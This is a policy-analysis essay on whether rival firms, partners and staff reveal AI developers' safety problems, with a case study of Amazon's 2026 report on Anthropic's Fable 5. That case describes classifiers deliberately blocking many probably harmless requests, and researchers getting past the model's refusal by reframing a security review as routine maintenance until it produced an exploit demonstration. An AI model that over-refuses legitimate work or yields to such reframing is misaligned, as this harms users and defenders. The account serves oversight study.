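# Competing insiders as a source of safety information about AI developers

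## Who holds inside information about an AI developer

A competing insider is a person or company that has non-public knowledge of an AI developer and gains when the developer, or another insider, loses business, control, money or reputation. AI developers are companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. They depend heavily on cloud companies that rent them computers, investors who pay for training, and business customers who build products on the finished models. Engineers move between all of these firms. Many of these parties also sell their own AI or hold shares in a rival. Whether their rivalry exposes safety problems matters to external oversight, which is the scrutiny of a developer by regulators, legislators, courts, independent evaluators and journalists outside its control.

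These outsiders start with fairly little information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including safety and security practices and pre-release testing. Developers publish documents about their models, but they mostly choose what to include. Unless someone who knows talks or an authority forces the company to answer, outsiders won't learn that a model failed a test, that there was a break-in, that staff are using a powerful unreleased model, or that managers skipped a safety review to meet a launch date.

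Compelling companies to disclose information is slow. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered five companies to produce documents about their AI partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows such demands without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The resulting report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), came out a year later and uses company evidence only up to September 2024. FTC staff removed many names and figures to protect trade secrets, so a typical finding refers to "at least one" partnership without identifying it. Microsoft and OpenAI have since rewritten their agreement twice.

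### What a cloud provider can see

The FTC study covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the FTC's summary, the three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment, and each of the cloud companies also develops AI models.

A cloud provider learns some of what it knows about a developer through hosting. It can see how much computing power the developer uses and plans to use. In internal papers, one provider compared this to a crystal ball showing years of future demand. The provider's engineers also meet the developer's engineers regularly to fix faults. If the provider resells the developer's models to its own customers, it learns how widely they use them. FTC staff found that in at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the partner's cloud.

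Contracts give partners and investors much more information. Contractual "information rights" entitle them to see a developer's confidential information, and in at least one case these rights expressly covered financial and performance data. One provider tracked its partner's weekly revenue and customer numbers. More than one had access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with the right to test or sell it. At least one received advance notice of important decisions. At least one partnership also let the two companies place engineers in each other's teams, where they might spend most of their working time. A respondent called these engineers "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

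The FTC's study is a weak guide to whether a cloud provider hears about incidents or failed safety tests, because its questions dealt with the agreements, their practical effects, competition, inputs such as chips and talent, and what the companies had told other governments. But it does establish that a provider may be able to find out for itself. A company that has a copy of a model, permission to test it and employees sitting with the people who built it does not have to wait for the developer's test report.

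The Microsoft-OpenAI agreement shows how far such rights can reach. Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025 that it held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company, worth about $135 billion, and had rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It also had rights to OpenAI's research, defined as the confidential methods used to develop models and systems, until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first. AGI is roughly AI that equals people at almost all mental tasks. The research rights covered "models intended for internal deployment or research only", which are the models a regulator or journalist is least likely to know about. They excluded model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but only because Microsoft already had rights to those under other terms.

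Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in April 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), it is still OpenAI's primary cloud partner and a major shareholder, but its licence to OpenAI's models and products, which runs through 2032, is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap. The research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted that these payments no longer depend on whether OpenAI reaches AGI. Microsoft's announcement does not mention the research clause, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has the same claim on OpenAI's unreleased models.

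For oversight, a licence to use a technology is also less useful than a right to information about it. Neither announcement lists a duty for OpenAI to tell Microsoft about failed tests or security incidents, or permission for Microsoft to pass such information to a regulator. The October terms did require "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI, without specifying who would set or check them.

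### Investors, business partners, staff and directors

An investor without a hosting business sees less, mostly accounts, forecasts and whatever the company shows when it raises money. Its right to information comes from the investment contract, which usually also requires confidentiality. Speaking publicly about a safety problem lowers the value of its own shares, so it has a strong reason to raise the problem privately or say nothing, unless it has a larger stake in a rival. A large holding does not always give an investor the power to correct the problem from inside. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock-market listing, describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners".

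Commercial partners, such as a software company that builds a developer's model into its product, know how the model behaves in use. They may get early versions, and they receive complaints from their own customers, but they rarely see the developer's internal tests. A partner that speaks up may win better terms or an excuse to switch supplier, but it risks losing access to a model its product needs. Its licence and any confidentiality agreement also limit what it can disclose. Some partners also compete with the developer. At the time of the FTC staff report, Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri were, according to press reports, using or about to use models from developers whose own voice assistants threatened to replace them.

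Current staff are closest to the relevant facts. A safety researcher may have run the test in question, and an engineer may have watched the incident happen, though large companies restrict access and few employees see everything. Most have little to gain from speaking out beyond personal satisfaction or a better chance of getting the problem fixed, and they can lose their jobs and shares they have not yet earned. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that they are bound by broad nondisclosure agreements and by trade-secret law, under which a company can sue an employee who reveals valuable confidential information and prosecutors can bring charges. Federal law makes an exception for someone who tells a government official or a lawyer in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exception does not cover dangers that break no law,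 though California has since narrowed this gap for some catastrophic risks.

Former employees no longer fear dismissal, but their knowledge quickly goes out of date and earlier promises to the company still bind them. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between keeping their vested equity (shares they had already earned) and being free to criticise the company. The non-disparagement agreement would have barred them for life from speaking ill of OpenAI, even about facts already public. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms from future contracts, but LawAI points out that the law allowing a company to ask for such a promise had not changed. Former staff also become competitors more often than other individuals do. FTC staff report that within six months in 2024, the chief executives of three AI start-ups, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI, moved to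 senior AI posts at Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A researcher who joins a rival has a new reason to find fault with the old employer, but the new employer would often prefer that nobody discussed safety practices at all.

Directors learn about strategy, budgets and legal problems, largely from what managers tell them. They owe the company loyalty and confidentiality, and if they quarrel with it publicly they can lose the seat that gives them knowledge and influence. They may also have divided interests. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years, until 2023. Microsoft later had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, and gave up that place in 2024 while continuing to receive information from OpenAI. Anthropic has tried to seat directors whose position does not depend on investors. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in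 the company generally elects the majority of its board. If this works as intended, those directors have less to gain from a rival's success, but also less of the commercial motive that might lead a competing insider to speak.

### When supplier, investor and rival are one company

The largest insiders hold several of these roles at once. Microsoft hosts OpenAI, owns part of it, licenses its models and, under the October 2025 terms, may pursue AGI alone or with others. It is doing so with its own large models, as Sweezy reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026). It has also invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, according to Fortune (2026).

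Microsoft's accounts suggest that such a company may not be quick to report a competitor's failings. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it another $6 billion at the end of that year (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). An analysis described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. At the October 2025 valuation, a scandal that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would have cost Microsoft about $13.5 billion on paper, before any lost cloud business. Microsoft's own models would have to win a lot of customers to make up that loss.

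Amazon is in a similar position with Anthropic. Fortune reported that Amazon's holding was worth about $74 billion in April 2026, all in convertible notes and non-voting shares, and that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade. Fortune (2026) later attributed more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic. Amazon nevertheless took its concerns about an Anthropic model to senior US officials that June, GeekWire reported, so a large stake does not guarantee silence. By then Amazon had also planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which makes it even harder for outsiders to tell what Amazon stood to gain or lose.

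### Routes to the outside

An insider's choice of whom to tell affects how well anyone can check the claim. A regulator can receive documents in confidence and may have the power to demand more, but the public may then hear nothing for months, if ever. Legislators can question people under oath and in public, though usually some time after the event and on subjects the legislators choose.

Courts produce the strongest evidence. During the discovery stage of a US lawsuit, each side can compel the other to provide documents and sworn testimony, and a judge may later make some of it public. What comes out depends on the subject of the dispute. In September 2026, newly unsealed documents revealed internal discussions at Microsoft and OpenAI about using news articles for training, as dpa-AFX reported in *Unsealed Documents Highlight Microsoft And OpenAI Concerns Over Use Of News Content* (2026).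 Those discussions had no bearing on whether the models were safe.

An independent evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR that tests models or investigates incidents, can sometimes repeat the test behind a claim, and is better placed to do so than anyone else an insider might tell. It generally needs the developer's cooperation to access anything unreleased. Journalists work faster, can protect a source's name and can compare several accounts, but the federal exception for trade secrets does not cover telling a reporter. Posting on social media is faster still, but nobody checks the post before publication, and the author usually gives up anonymity.

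### What would count as reliable

Five questions help to judge any disclosure, whoever makes it.

1. Was the claim true? The best case is a verifiable claim, one that the recipient can check against a document, log, test or sworn statement without trusting the informant. Often the basic fact is right and the account of its seriousness is not.
2. Was it new, or did outsiders already know?
3. Did it concern safety, meaning the danger a model poses or the way its developer tests, secures and releases it? A good deal of what rivals reveal about each other concerns money and control.
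4. Did it arrive in time for someone to prevent the harm or alter the decision?
5. What did it change? An official can act on a false claim or ignore a true one, so the effect of a disclosure is no proof of its accuracy.

Competing insiders would be a reliable source if they revealed most serious problems and if most of their claims were right. The second condition can hold without the first. Suppose that developers had ten serious safety problems in a year, and that insiders correctly reported four of them and made one false allegation. Four of the insiders' five claims would be right, but a regulator who relied on them alone would miss six of the ten problems.

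The accuracy of insiders' claims is much easier to measure than how much insiders leave out, because claims can be compared with later evidence, but nobody has a list of the problems that were never disclosed. The nearest substitute is an old event that surfaces years later, typically in a lawsuit, with records of who knew about it at the time and told no one.

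## When competing informants bring out the truth, and when they do not

Economists have studied self-interested informants since at least the 1980s, mostly with courts, product markets and legislatures in mind. Their models predict which kinds of fact an informant will hold back, but they can't be used to count the AI safety problems that nobody disclosed. In each model, a decision-maker such as a judge, buyer or regulator has to act on what better-informed people choose to reveal. The outcome depends mainly on whether those people can prove what they say, what they want the decision-maker to do, and what they stand to lose by speaking.

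### Facts that an informant can prove

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In their model, informants can prove what they know and cannot forge proof, but they may stay silent. Under these assumptions, a developer could withhold a bad test result but could not produce a good result from a test it never ran.

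What a listener can learn from a single informant depends on how the listener interprets silence. Suppose a developer can either show a regulator its model's score on a safety test, from 1 to 10, or say nothing. If the regulator at first assumes that a silent developer has an average score, between 5 and 6, every developer with a 6 or better will disclose. The regulator then works out that the silent ones score 5 or below, with an average of 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 disclose as well. This continues until only a developer with a 1 has nothing to gain by disclosing, so the regulator can infer that a silent developer scored 1. Economists call this process unravelling. If the regulator is naive and draws no conclusion from silence, it keeps assuming that silent developers are average, so those with a 6 or better disclose and the rest stay silent.

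Even a suspicious regulator cannot count on informants to disclose everything they know. An informant may have no evidence, a possibility that Kartik, Lee and Suen include in their model in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026), and nobody can prove that they know nothing. A developer that never tested its model for dangerous abilities therefore looks the same to the regulator as one that ran the test and hid the result. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) adds that some withholding can survive when the listener has only a few actions to choose from, even if the informant could prove any true fact. This roughly describes a regulator that can only permit or block a release. The developer may do best with a statement vague enough to cover both good and mediocre results, as long as good results are likely enough that the regulator still permits the release.

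Competition among informants can make up for a listener's naivety about their motives. Milgrom and Roberts argue that this works if, for any mistaken conclusion the listener might reach, at least one informed party would prefer the decision the listener would make with all the facts. When the listener reaches a mistaken conclusion, that party has proof of the truth, loses nothing by presenting it, and knows that the listener will then change course. It therefore presents the proof, and the listener corrects the mistake.

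A regulator can make two mistakes about a model release. If it wrongly thinks the model is safe, a rival that wants the release delayed has a reason to prove the fault. If it wrongly thinks the model is dangerous, the developer has a reason to prove otherwise. The rival can be relied on only if it knows about the fault and does not have the same fault in its own model. Milgrom and Roberts say that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed. Either the parties' interests have to be sufficiently opposed, or the decision-maker has to be trying to advance those parties' own welfare, which is not really a regulator's job.

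The argument also assumes that informants lose nothing by presenting proof. Kartik and colleagues drop this assumption and let each informant hold different evidence. When disclosing does not hurt informants, adding a second does not change what the first reveals. When it does hurt them, each reveals less because the other is there. An informant who stays silent to avoid that harm leaves the listener with a worse opinion of their case than their evidence deserves. But they expect the other informant's evidence to correct part of that error, so they gain less by speaking. The listener can end up worse off with two informants than with one, even if the two want opposite things.

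The effect reverses if hiding evidence, rather than disclosing it, costs money. Silence leaves the listener with too favourable a view, but the informant expects others to correct it, so concealment is no longer worth the expense. In this case, an extra informant always helps. Kartik and colleagues give the example of the $70 million fine that US road-safety regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury.

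### Claims that nobody can prove

Advice often comes without proof. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) studied a decision-maker who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the facts, both can say anything without penalty, and both want a different decision from the one that is best for the decision-maker. If they are biased in the same direction, the decision-maker does just as well by consulting only the less biased one, because neither has a reason to correct an exaggeration that serves them both. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, because each has reason to object when the other overstates. An extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can even bring out the whole truth.

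Lying usually carries a penalty, and bigger lies tend to carry larger ones. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) model this in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, where a source can misstate the facts but risks more legal or reputational damage the further its report is from the truth. In their benchmark, a single source tells the truth in clear-cut cases and gives the same inflated report across a range of doubtful ones. A second source with the opposite bias limits this inflation but adds some distortion of its own. Whether the decision-maker gains depends on how much the second source would lose by lying. If it would lose enough, its own distortion disappears while it continues to restrain the first source.

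A rival that would suffer little for a false accusation is therefore a doubtful addition to a regulator's sources. The benefit of adding a second source also assumes a decision-maker who is not especially sceptical. Sanesi and Vaccari note that a sceptical enough decision-maker can get nearly all the facts from one biased source, and can do better that way than with two.

Laboratory evidence also gives some reason for caution. In an experiment reported in *Trust me* (2022), sellers could lie about the quality of their goods, and both buyers and sellers did worse when sellers competed. The danger, according to the paper, is that sellers of poor goods feel obliged to lie more when they have competitors, which makes messages in general less informative. Because these sellers were describing their own goods, the result is more relevant to how AI companies advertise their safety than to how they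 accuse one another.

### Who goes looking for evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that the informants already know the facts. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked who will find them. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, give a compact version of the argument. A decision-maker needs evidence for and against a change of policy and hires people to search for it. A contract cannot specify the quality of the evidence, so the decision-maker pays them according to the decision that follows. If a lone investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the findings cancel out, the policy stays as it was, and the investigator earns no more than someone who found nothing.

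Suppose that each side of the question takes one search, that each search has a 40% chance of success, and that an investigator earns a bonus only if the policy changes. One search gives a 40% chance of the bonus. Two searches give 48%, because the bonus then depends on exactly one of them succeeding, so the second search adds only 8 percentage points. The bonus must therefore be 12.5 times the cost of a search to get the investigator to do both. Now suppose that two advocates do the searching instead, and each earns a bonus only if the decision goes their way. An advocate who searches wins when their search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens 24% of the time, and an advocate who does not search never wins. Each advocate therefore needs a bonus of only about 4.2 times the cost of a search. If searches succeed half the time or more, no bonus of this kind will persuade the investigator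 to search both sides.

This argument supports adversarial systems such as courts, but it applies only partly to AI companies. In the model, the decision-maker sets the reward so that advocates look for the information it needs. Nobody pays Google to investigate OpenAI on the public's behalf. Any reward would come from the market, so Google would have reason to look for whatever might win over customers. That could be a safety fault at OpenAI, but it could equally be a high price or an unreliable service. Beniers and colleagues point out that people who have to pay for evidence look only for the kind they would want to use.

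### Fire alarms and police patrols

A regulator could also do its own checking. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let affected citizens and interest groups complain, and act when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress preferred fire alarms, which take legislators much less time, and that critics had largely mistaken this preference for neglect. An AI regulator would be patrolling if it tested models itself, and relying on a fire alarm if it waited for Amazon or a departing engineer to complain.

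Alarms save effort only if the people who hear them can tell which to believe. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models a legislator who must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing exactly what it would do. An informed third party tells the legislator whether the proposal is better or worse than current policy, but may lie. Another source may reveal the truth before the decision, and the third party is then penalised if it lied. The legislator can also spend resources to investigate.

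They found four conditions under which the legislator can learn from the alarm.

- Lying carries a penalty. What counts is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. If a false accusation costs $20 million and has a 25% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is $5 million. An informant who would gain $3 million from a lie will not tell it, but one who would gain $50 million might. The listener therefore learns that either the accusation is true or the accuser had more than $5 million at stake.
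- Someone with knowledge has taken a visible and costly step. In the model this is the agency, which would not pay to propose a trivial change. The same reasoning applies to an informant who gives up money or a job in order to speak.
- The informant probably wants the same outcome as the listener, and so has little reason to mislead.
- Somebody may check the claim before the decision. This helps the listener directly and also discourages lies.

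With rare exceptions, no single condition is necessary or sufficient, but a legislator learns nothing from the alarm if none of them holds. Lupia and McCubbins also suggest using rivals to check each other. An informant who expects to be useful to officials again has a reputation to protect, and an adversary would enjoy damaging it. A large cloud company that deals with the same officials year after year therefore has much more reason to be careful than an anonymous source does.

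### A worked example

Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an informant's motives can matter. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of new models have a serious fault, and that a regulator hears from one of two companies. The first, a rival of the developer, makes accusations about 90% of faulty models but also about 50% of sound ones, because an accusation helps it either way. The second, a partner with money invested in the developer, makes accusations about only 10% of faulty models and 1% of sound ones.

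Of 1,000 models, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. The rival accuses 90 of the faulty ones and 450 of the sound ones, so 90 of its 540 accusations are right, or about 17%. The partner reports 10 faulty models and 9 sound ones, so 10 of its 19 reports are right, or about 53%.

| Informant | Speaks if the model is faulty | Speaks if the model is sound | Chance of a fault after it speaks | Chance of a fault after it stays silent |
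|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 90% | 50% | about 17% | about 2% |
| Invested partner | 10% | 1% | about 53% | about 9% |

The partner's accusations are much more believable than the rival's because the partner has something to lose by speaking. For the same reason, it stays silent about 90 of the 100 faulty models, so its silence should do little to reassure a regulator. The rival's silence is more informative than its accusations because it rarely fails to report a real fault.

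The rival's accusations are more useful if the regulator can check them. A regulator with the staff to examine 540 models would expect to find 54 faults if it chose them at random, but it would find 90 if it examined the 540 that the rival accused. If the prospect of a check, with a penalty for false claims, made the rival accuse only 5% of sound models, about 67% of the models it accused would be faulty.

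In practice the regulator has to guess how often each company speaks, and many companies are both partner and rival. Amazon, which took its concerns about an Anthropic model to US officials in 2026, had a large stake in Anthropic and AI models of its own. Suppose an official thinks an informant is equally likely to behave like the partner or like the rival. The informant's report then raises the probability to only about 18%, well below the midpoint between the two cases, which is about 35%. Rivals speak so much more often than partners that a company of unknown motive that has spoken has probably behaved like a rival.

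### What AI insiders know and can prove

Milgrom and Roberts' result requires a party that both knows about the problem and wants it known, but in the AI industry the people who know are often not the people with a motive to speak. A competing developer can buy access to a released model and test it like anybody else, so it is well placed to find a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards). But it normally cannot see the other company's logs, unreleased models or cancelled safety reviews. Staff and cloud providers may see some of these, but they have more to lose by speaking.

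This makes both the rival's accusations and its silence less informative. Suppose the rival in the worked example learns of only one serious fault in five, and treats the other faulty models just as it treats sound ones. It would then accuse 58% of faulty models instead of 90%. An accusation would raise the probability of a fault from 10% to only about 11%. Silence would lower it to about 8.5%, so a regulator would learn almost nothing from it.

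Rivals may not try very hard to catch up, either. In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey studied two adversaries who pay to gather public evidence before someone else decides. Their theory predicts that when evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side collects less and the other collects more. Laboratory subjects behaved much as predicted, making mistakes about 15% of the time. A developer can study its own model far more cheaply than any competitor can, so most of the evidence is likely to come from the company with the greatest interest in a favourable result.

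Some claims are also easier to prove than others. A regulator with access to the model can rerun a jailbreak within minutes, but an allegation that managers ignored their safety staff in a meeting is one person's word against another's unless there are documents or sworn testimony. Even when a jailbreak is confirmed, experts may disagree about whether the output would help a criminal, so an informant can prove the basic fact and still exaggerate its importance at little risk.

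In Milgrom and Roberts' model, a developer facing a false accusation can prove that its AI system is safe. A real developer can show that the system passed certain tests, but it cannot prove that no dangerous prompt exists. False alarms are therefore harder to correct than in their model, and a rival has more to gain by raising one.

Confidentiality makes this worse, because the law makes the evidence that is easiest to check the riskiest to disclose. An insider who hands over a test report has probably broken a contract and may have disclosed a trade secret, while one who tells a journalist that "the tests looked bad" takes a smaller risk. It also matters who receives the claim, since a court can punish false testimony, but a journalist can do little to an unreliable source beyond refusing to trust them again.

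### Partners who share the revenue

A partner that earns money from a developer wants much the same thing from a regulator as the developer does. If neither can prove its claims, Krishna and Morgan's result implies that asking Microsoft whether OpenAI's models are safe should add little to asking OpenAI, as long as the two companies' interests agree. If Microsoft has a log or a test result, the regulator should want it whatever Microsoft's motives are. But a partner has most reason to volunteer the results that reflect well on the developer.

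Having several partners may not solve this, even though only one of them has to speak. Kartik and colleagues' model suggests that when speaking is harmful to the speaker, a cloud provider, an investor and a business customer who each risk a lawsuit or a damaged relationship may each disclose less because the others might come forward. A duty to report serious incidents would reverse this if the fine for concealment were large enough to outweigh these risks. Each additional insider would then make the others more forthcoming.

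Such a duty makes reports less convincing. In the worked example, the invested partner was believable partly because it spoke against its own interest. If every partner has to report, a report no longer shows that the partner thought the problem worth a sacrifice, and officials will receive more reports that are minor or doubtful. The duty is still worthwhile if officials can check the reports, but not otherwise.

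### Facts that embarrass every competitor

Some facts would hurt every developer, for example if all their models shared a weakness, or if they all relied on a safety test that misses the danger it is meant to detect. Milgrom and Roberts' argument requires an informed party who prefers the truth to come out, and in such cases nobody in the industry does. The regulator goes on believing that the models are safe, because every company that could correct it would rather not.

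Companies can all stay silent about a fault they share without conspiring. Suppose that exposing a fault in a competitor's model would bring a company $50 million of new business. Its own model has the same fault, and there is a 60% chance that regulators would then test everyone, which would cost the company $100 million. Its expected loss of $60 million is larger than the $50 million gain, so it says nothing. Its competitors can make the same calculation. If its own model did not have the fault, the company would have a strong reason to speak.

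Coordination can make it easier for competitors to stay silent. *Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets* models buyers who go from seller to seller to learn which product suits them. If the sellers can coordinate, or can observe what buyers already believe, they may reveal no more than a monopolist would. If buyers' beliefs are private, one possible outcome is that sellers reveal everything as searching becomes nearly free. The paper is about how well products suit buyers, so it supports only an analogy with safety. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that having more AI companies would be enough to expose a fault they all share.

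Rivalry should therefore work best at exposing faults that set one company apart, such as a model being unusually easy to jailbreak. For faults that all the companies share, a regulator needs informants with no product to protect, such as academic researchers or former staff who have left the industry, or it has to inspect the companies itself. The shared interest in silence can also end when one developer fixes a common weakness before its competitors do, because it then gains by publicising the weakness. But it gains nothing until the fix is ready, and by then the public may have been exposed to the danger for months.

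## Amazon's warning to the White House about Anthropic's Fable 5

In June 2026 Amazon told senior US officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards on Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released two days earlier. The government restricted the model the next day, and Anthropic switched it off for users everywhere for almost three weeks. Amazon was Anthropic's investor, supplier, reseller and competitor. It was right that the safeguards had failed, but it is much less clear that the failure put anyone in danger.

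### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had said repeatedly that its Mythos models were too good at hacking to release to the public. From April it supplied them only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that those organisations could fix flaws in their own software before criminals found them. Amazon was one of the first 12 partners. On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. It supplied Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and put Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, on general sale.

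Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the most important of these safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block anything that looks like dangerous hacking. Attacks are hard to distinguish from defensive work because both start with looking for flaws in code. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin".

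Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 some code with publicly known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. When they presented the job as ordinary maintenance, it identified a number of flaws. In one case it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gave the fullest account of what happened next. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

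At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to an Axios report relayed in The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. On Friday the administration told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Shortly after 5 p.m. the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent an order under export-control law requiring Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everybody. The US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide use.

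Senior Anthropic engineers went to Washington for talks that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

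### Where the accounts conflict

It is uncertain whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. In Herrera and Nolan's account, which draws on people familiar with Amazon, Jassy raised the matter almost by accident. But Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Politico had quoted an unnamed source who said the government asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks". Both versions could be true, since officials might have asked for Amazon's opinion even if Jassy hadn't planned to give it on that call. If they did ask, the case is weaker evidence that competing insiders volunteer information.

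Jassy's intentions are also unclear. He reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, which suggests that he was not asking officials to single out Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls, but they thought he almost certainly knew how badly Anthropic and the administration were getting on.

They do not say exactly when Amazon told Anthropic, but some indirect evidence supports their claim that it did so first. On the night of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had given it only "verbal evidence". Yet Anthropic had already reviewed a written report that it believed was behind the order. It presumably got that report from someone else, and Amazon is the obvious candidate. AI companies also had a private channel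 for such warnings. *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses. Security researchers commonly give a software maker weeks or months to repair a flaw before telling others, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent, so Anthropic had very little time to respond whichever route Amazon used.

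Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's method. Semafor said it did not know how officials had reached this suspicion or what evidence they had, so the report is too weak to support a conclusion. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations. Misuse by a foreign group would help to explain the government's haste, but White House adviser David Sacks cited the jailbreak and Anthropic's response to it when he defended the order in public.

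The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic did on the Friday. Sacks wrote that Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model, and officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes and no earlier warning that the government saw a threat to national security. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source who knew the administration's thinking described Anthropic's first position as "this is not a real issue", while one close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. These accounts may describe the same calls, since Amodei was arguing that the finding was minor, and an official who thought it urgent could easily have heard that as a refusal.

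Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. Officials say Anthropic failed to honour a 2 June executive order on the security of advanced AI. The Decoder noted that Anthropic went ahead with the release before the order's review process existed.

### How much danger the jailbreak revealed

Officials believed that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, and reasoned that foreign adversaries could do whatever American researchers had done within days. One official told Axios that other available models did not pose the same risk because none exceeded the level Mythos had reached. Anthropic had said that a Mythos-class model was too dangerous for the public, then offered the public one with safeguards, and Amazon had shown that a user could get around them. The officials' argument therefore does not depend on the particular flaws that Amazon's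 researchers found.

Anthropic responded by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model tested, even Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

These results are good evidence that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but weaker evidence that the method was harmless. A simple flaw that all eight models can find does not show what the strongest of them would find in difficult code once a user had got past its safeguards. Testing this would require trying the same method on flaws that the weaker models miss, which Anthropic did not report doing.

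Anthropic called Amazon's finding a "borderline case" involving only routine defensive work. That seems fair for finding the flaws but generous for the exploit demonstration, given Anthropic's own rules. When it later published a detailed list of what Fable 5 should refuse, Anthropic classed finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, but exploit development as high-risk, and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits.

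Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing repairs, and that defenders do this every day. She would not call it a bypass. Her description and Anthropic's may refer to the same code, because a script that checks whether a repair works often has to attempt the attack.

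Moussouris co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software flaws, and she sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic chose her, and she had already spent years negotiating exemptions from export controls for defensive security work. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

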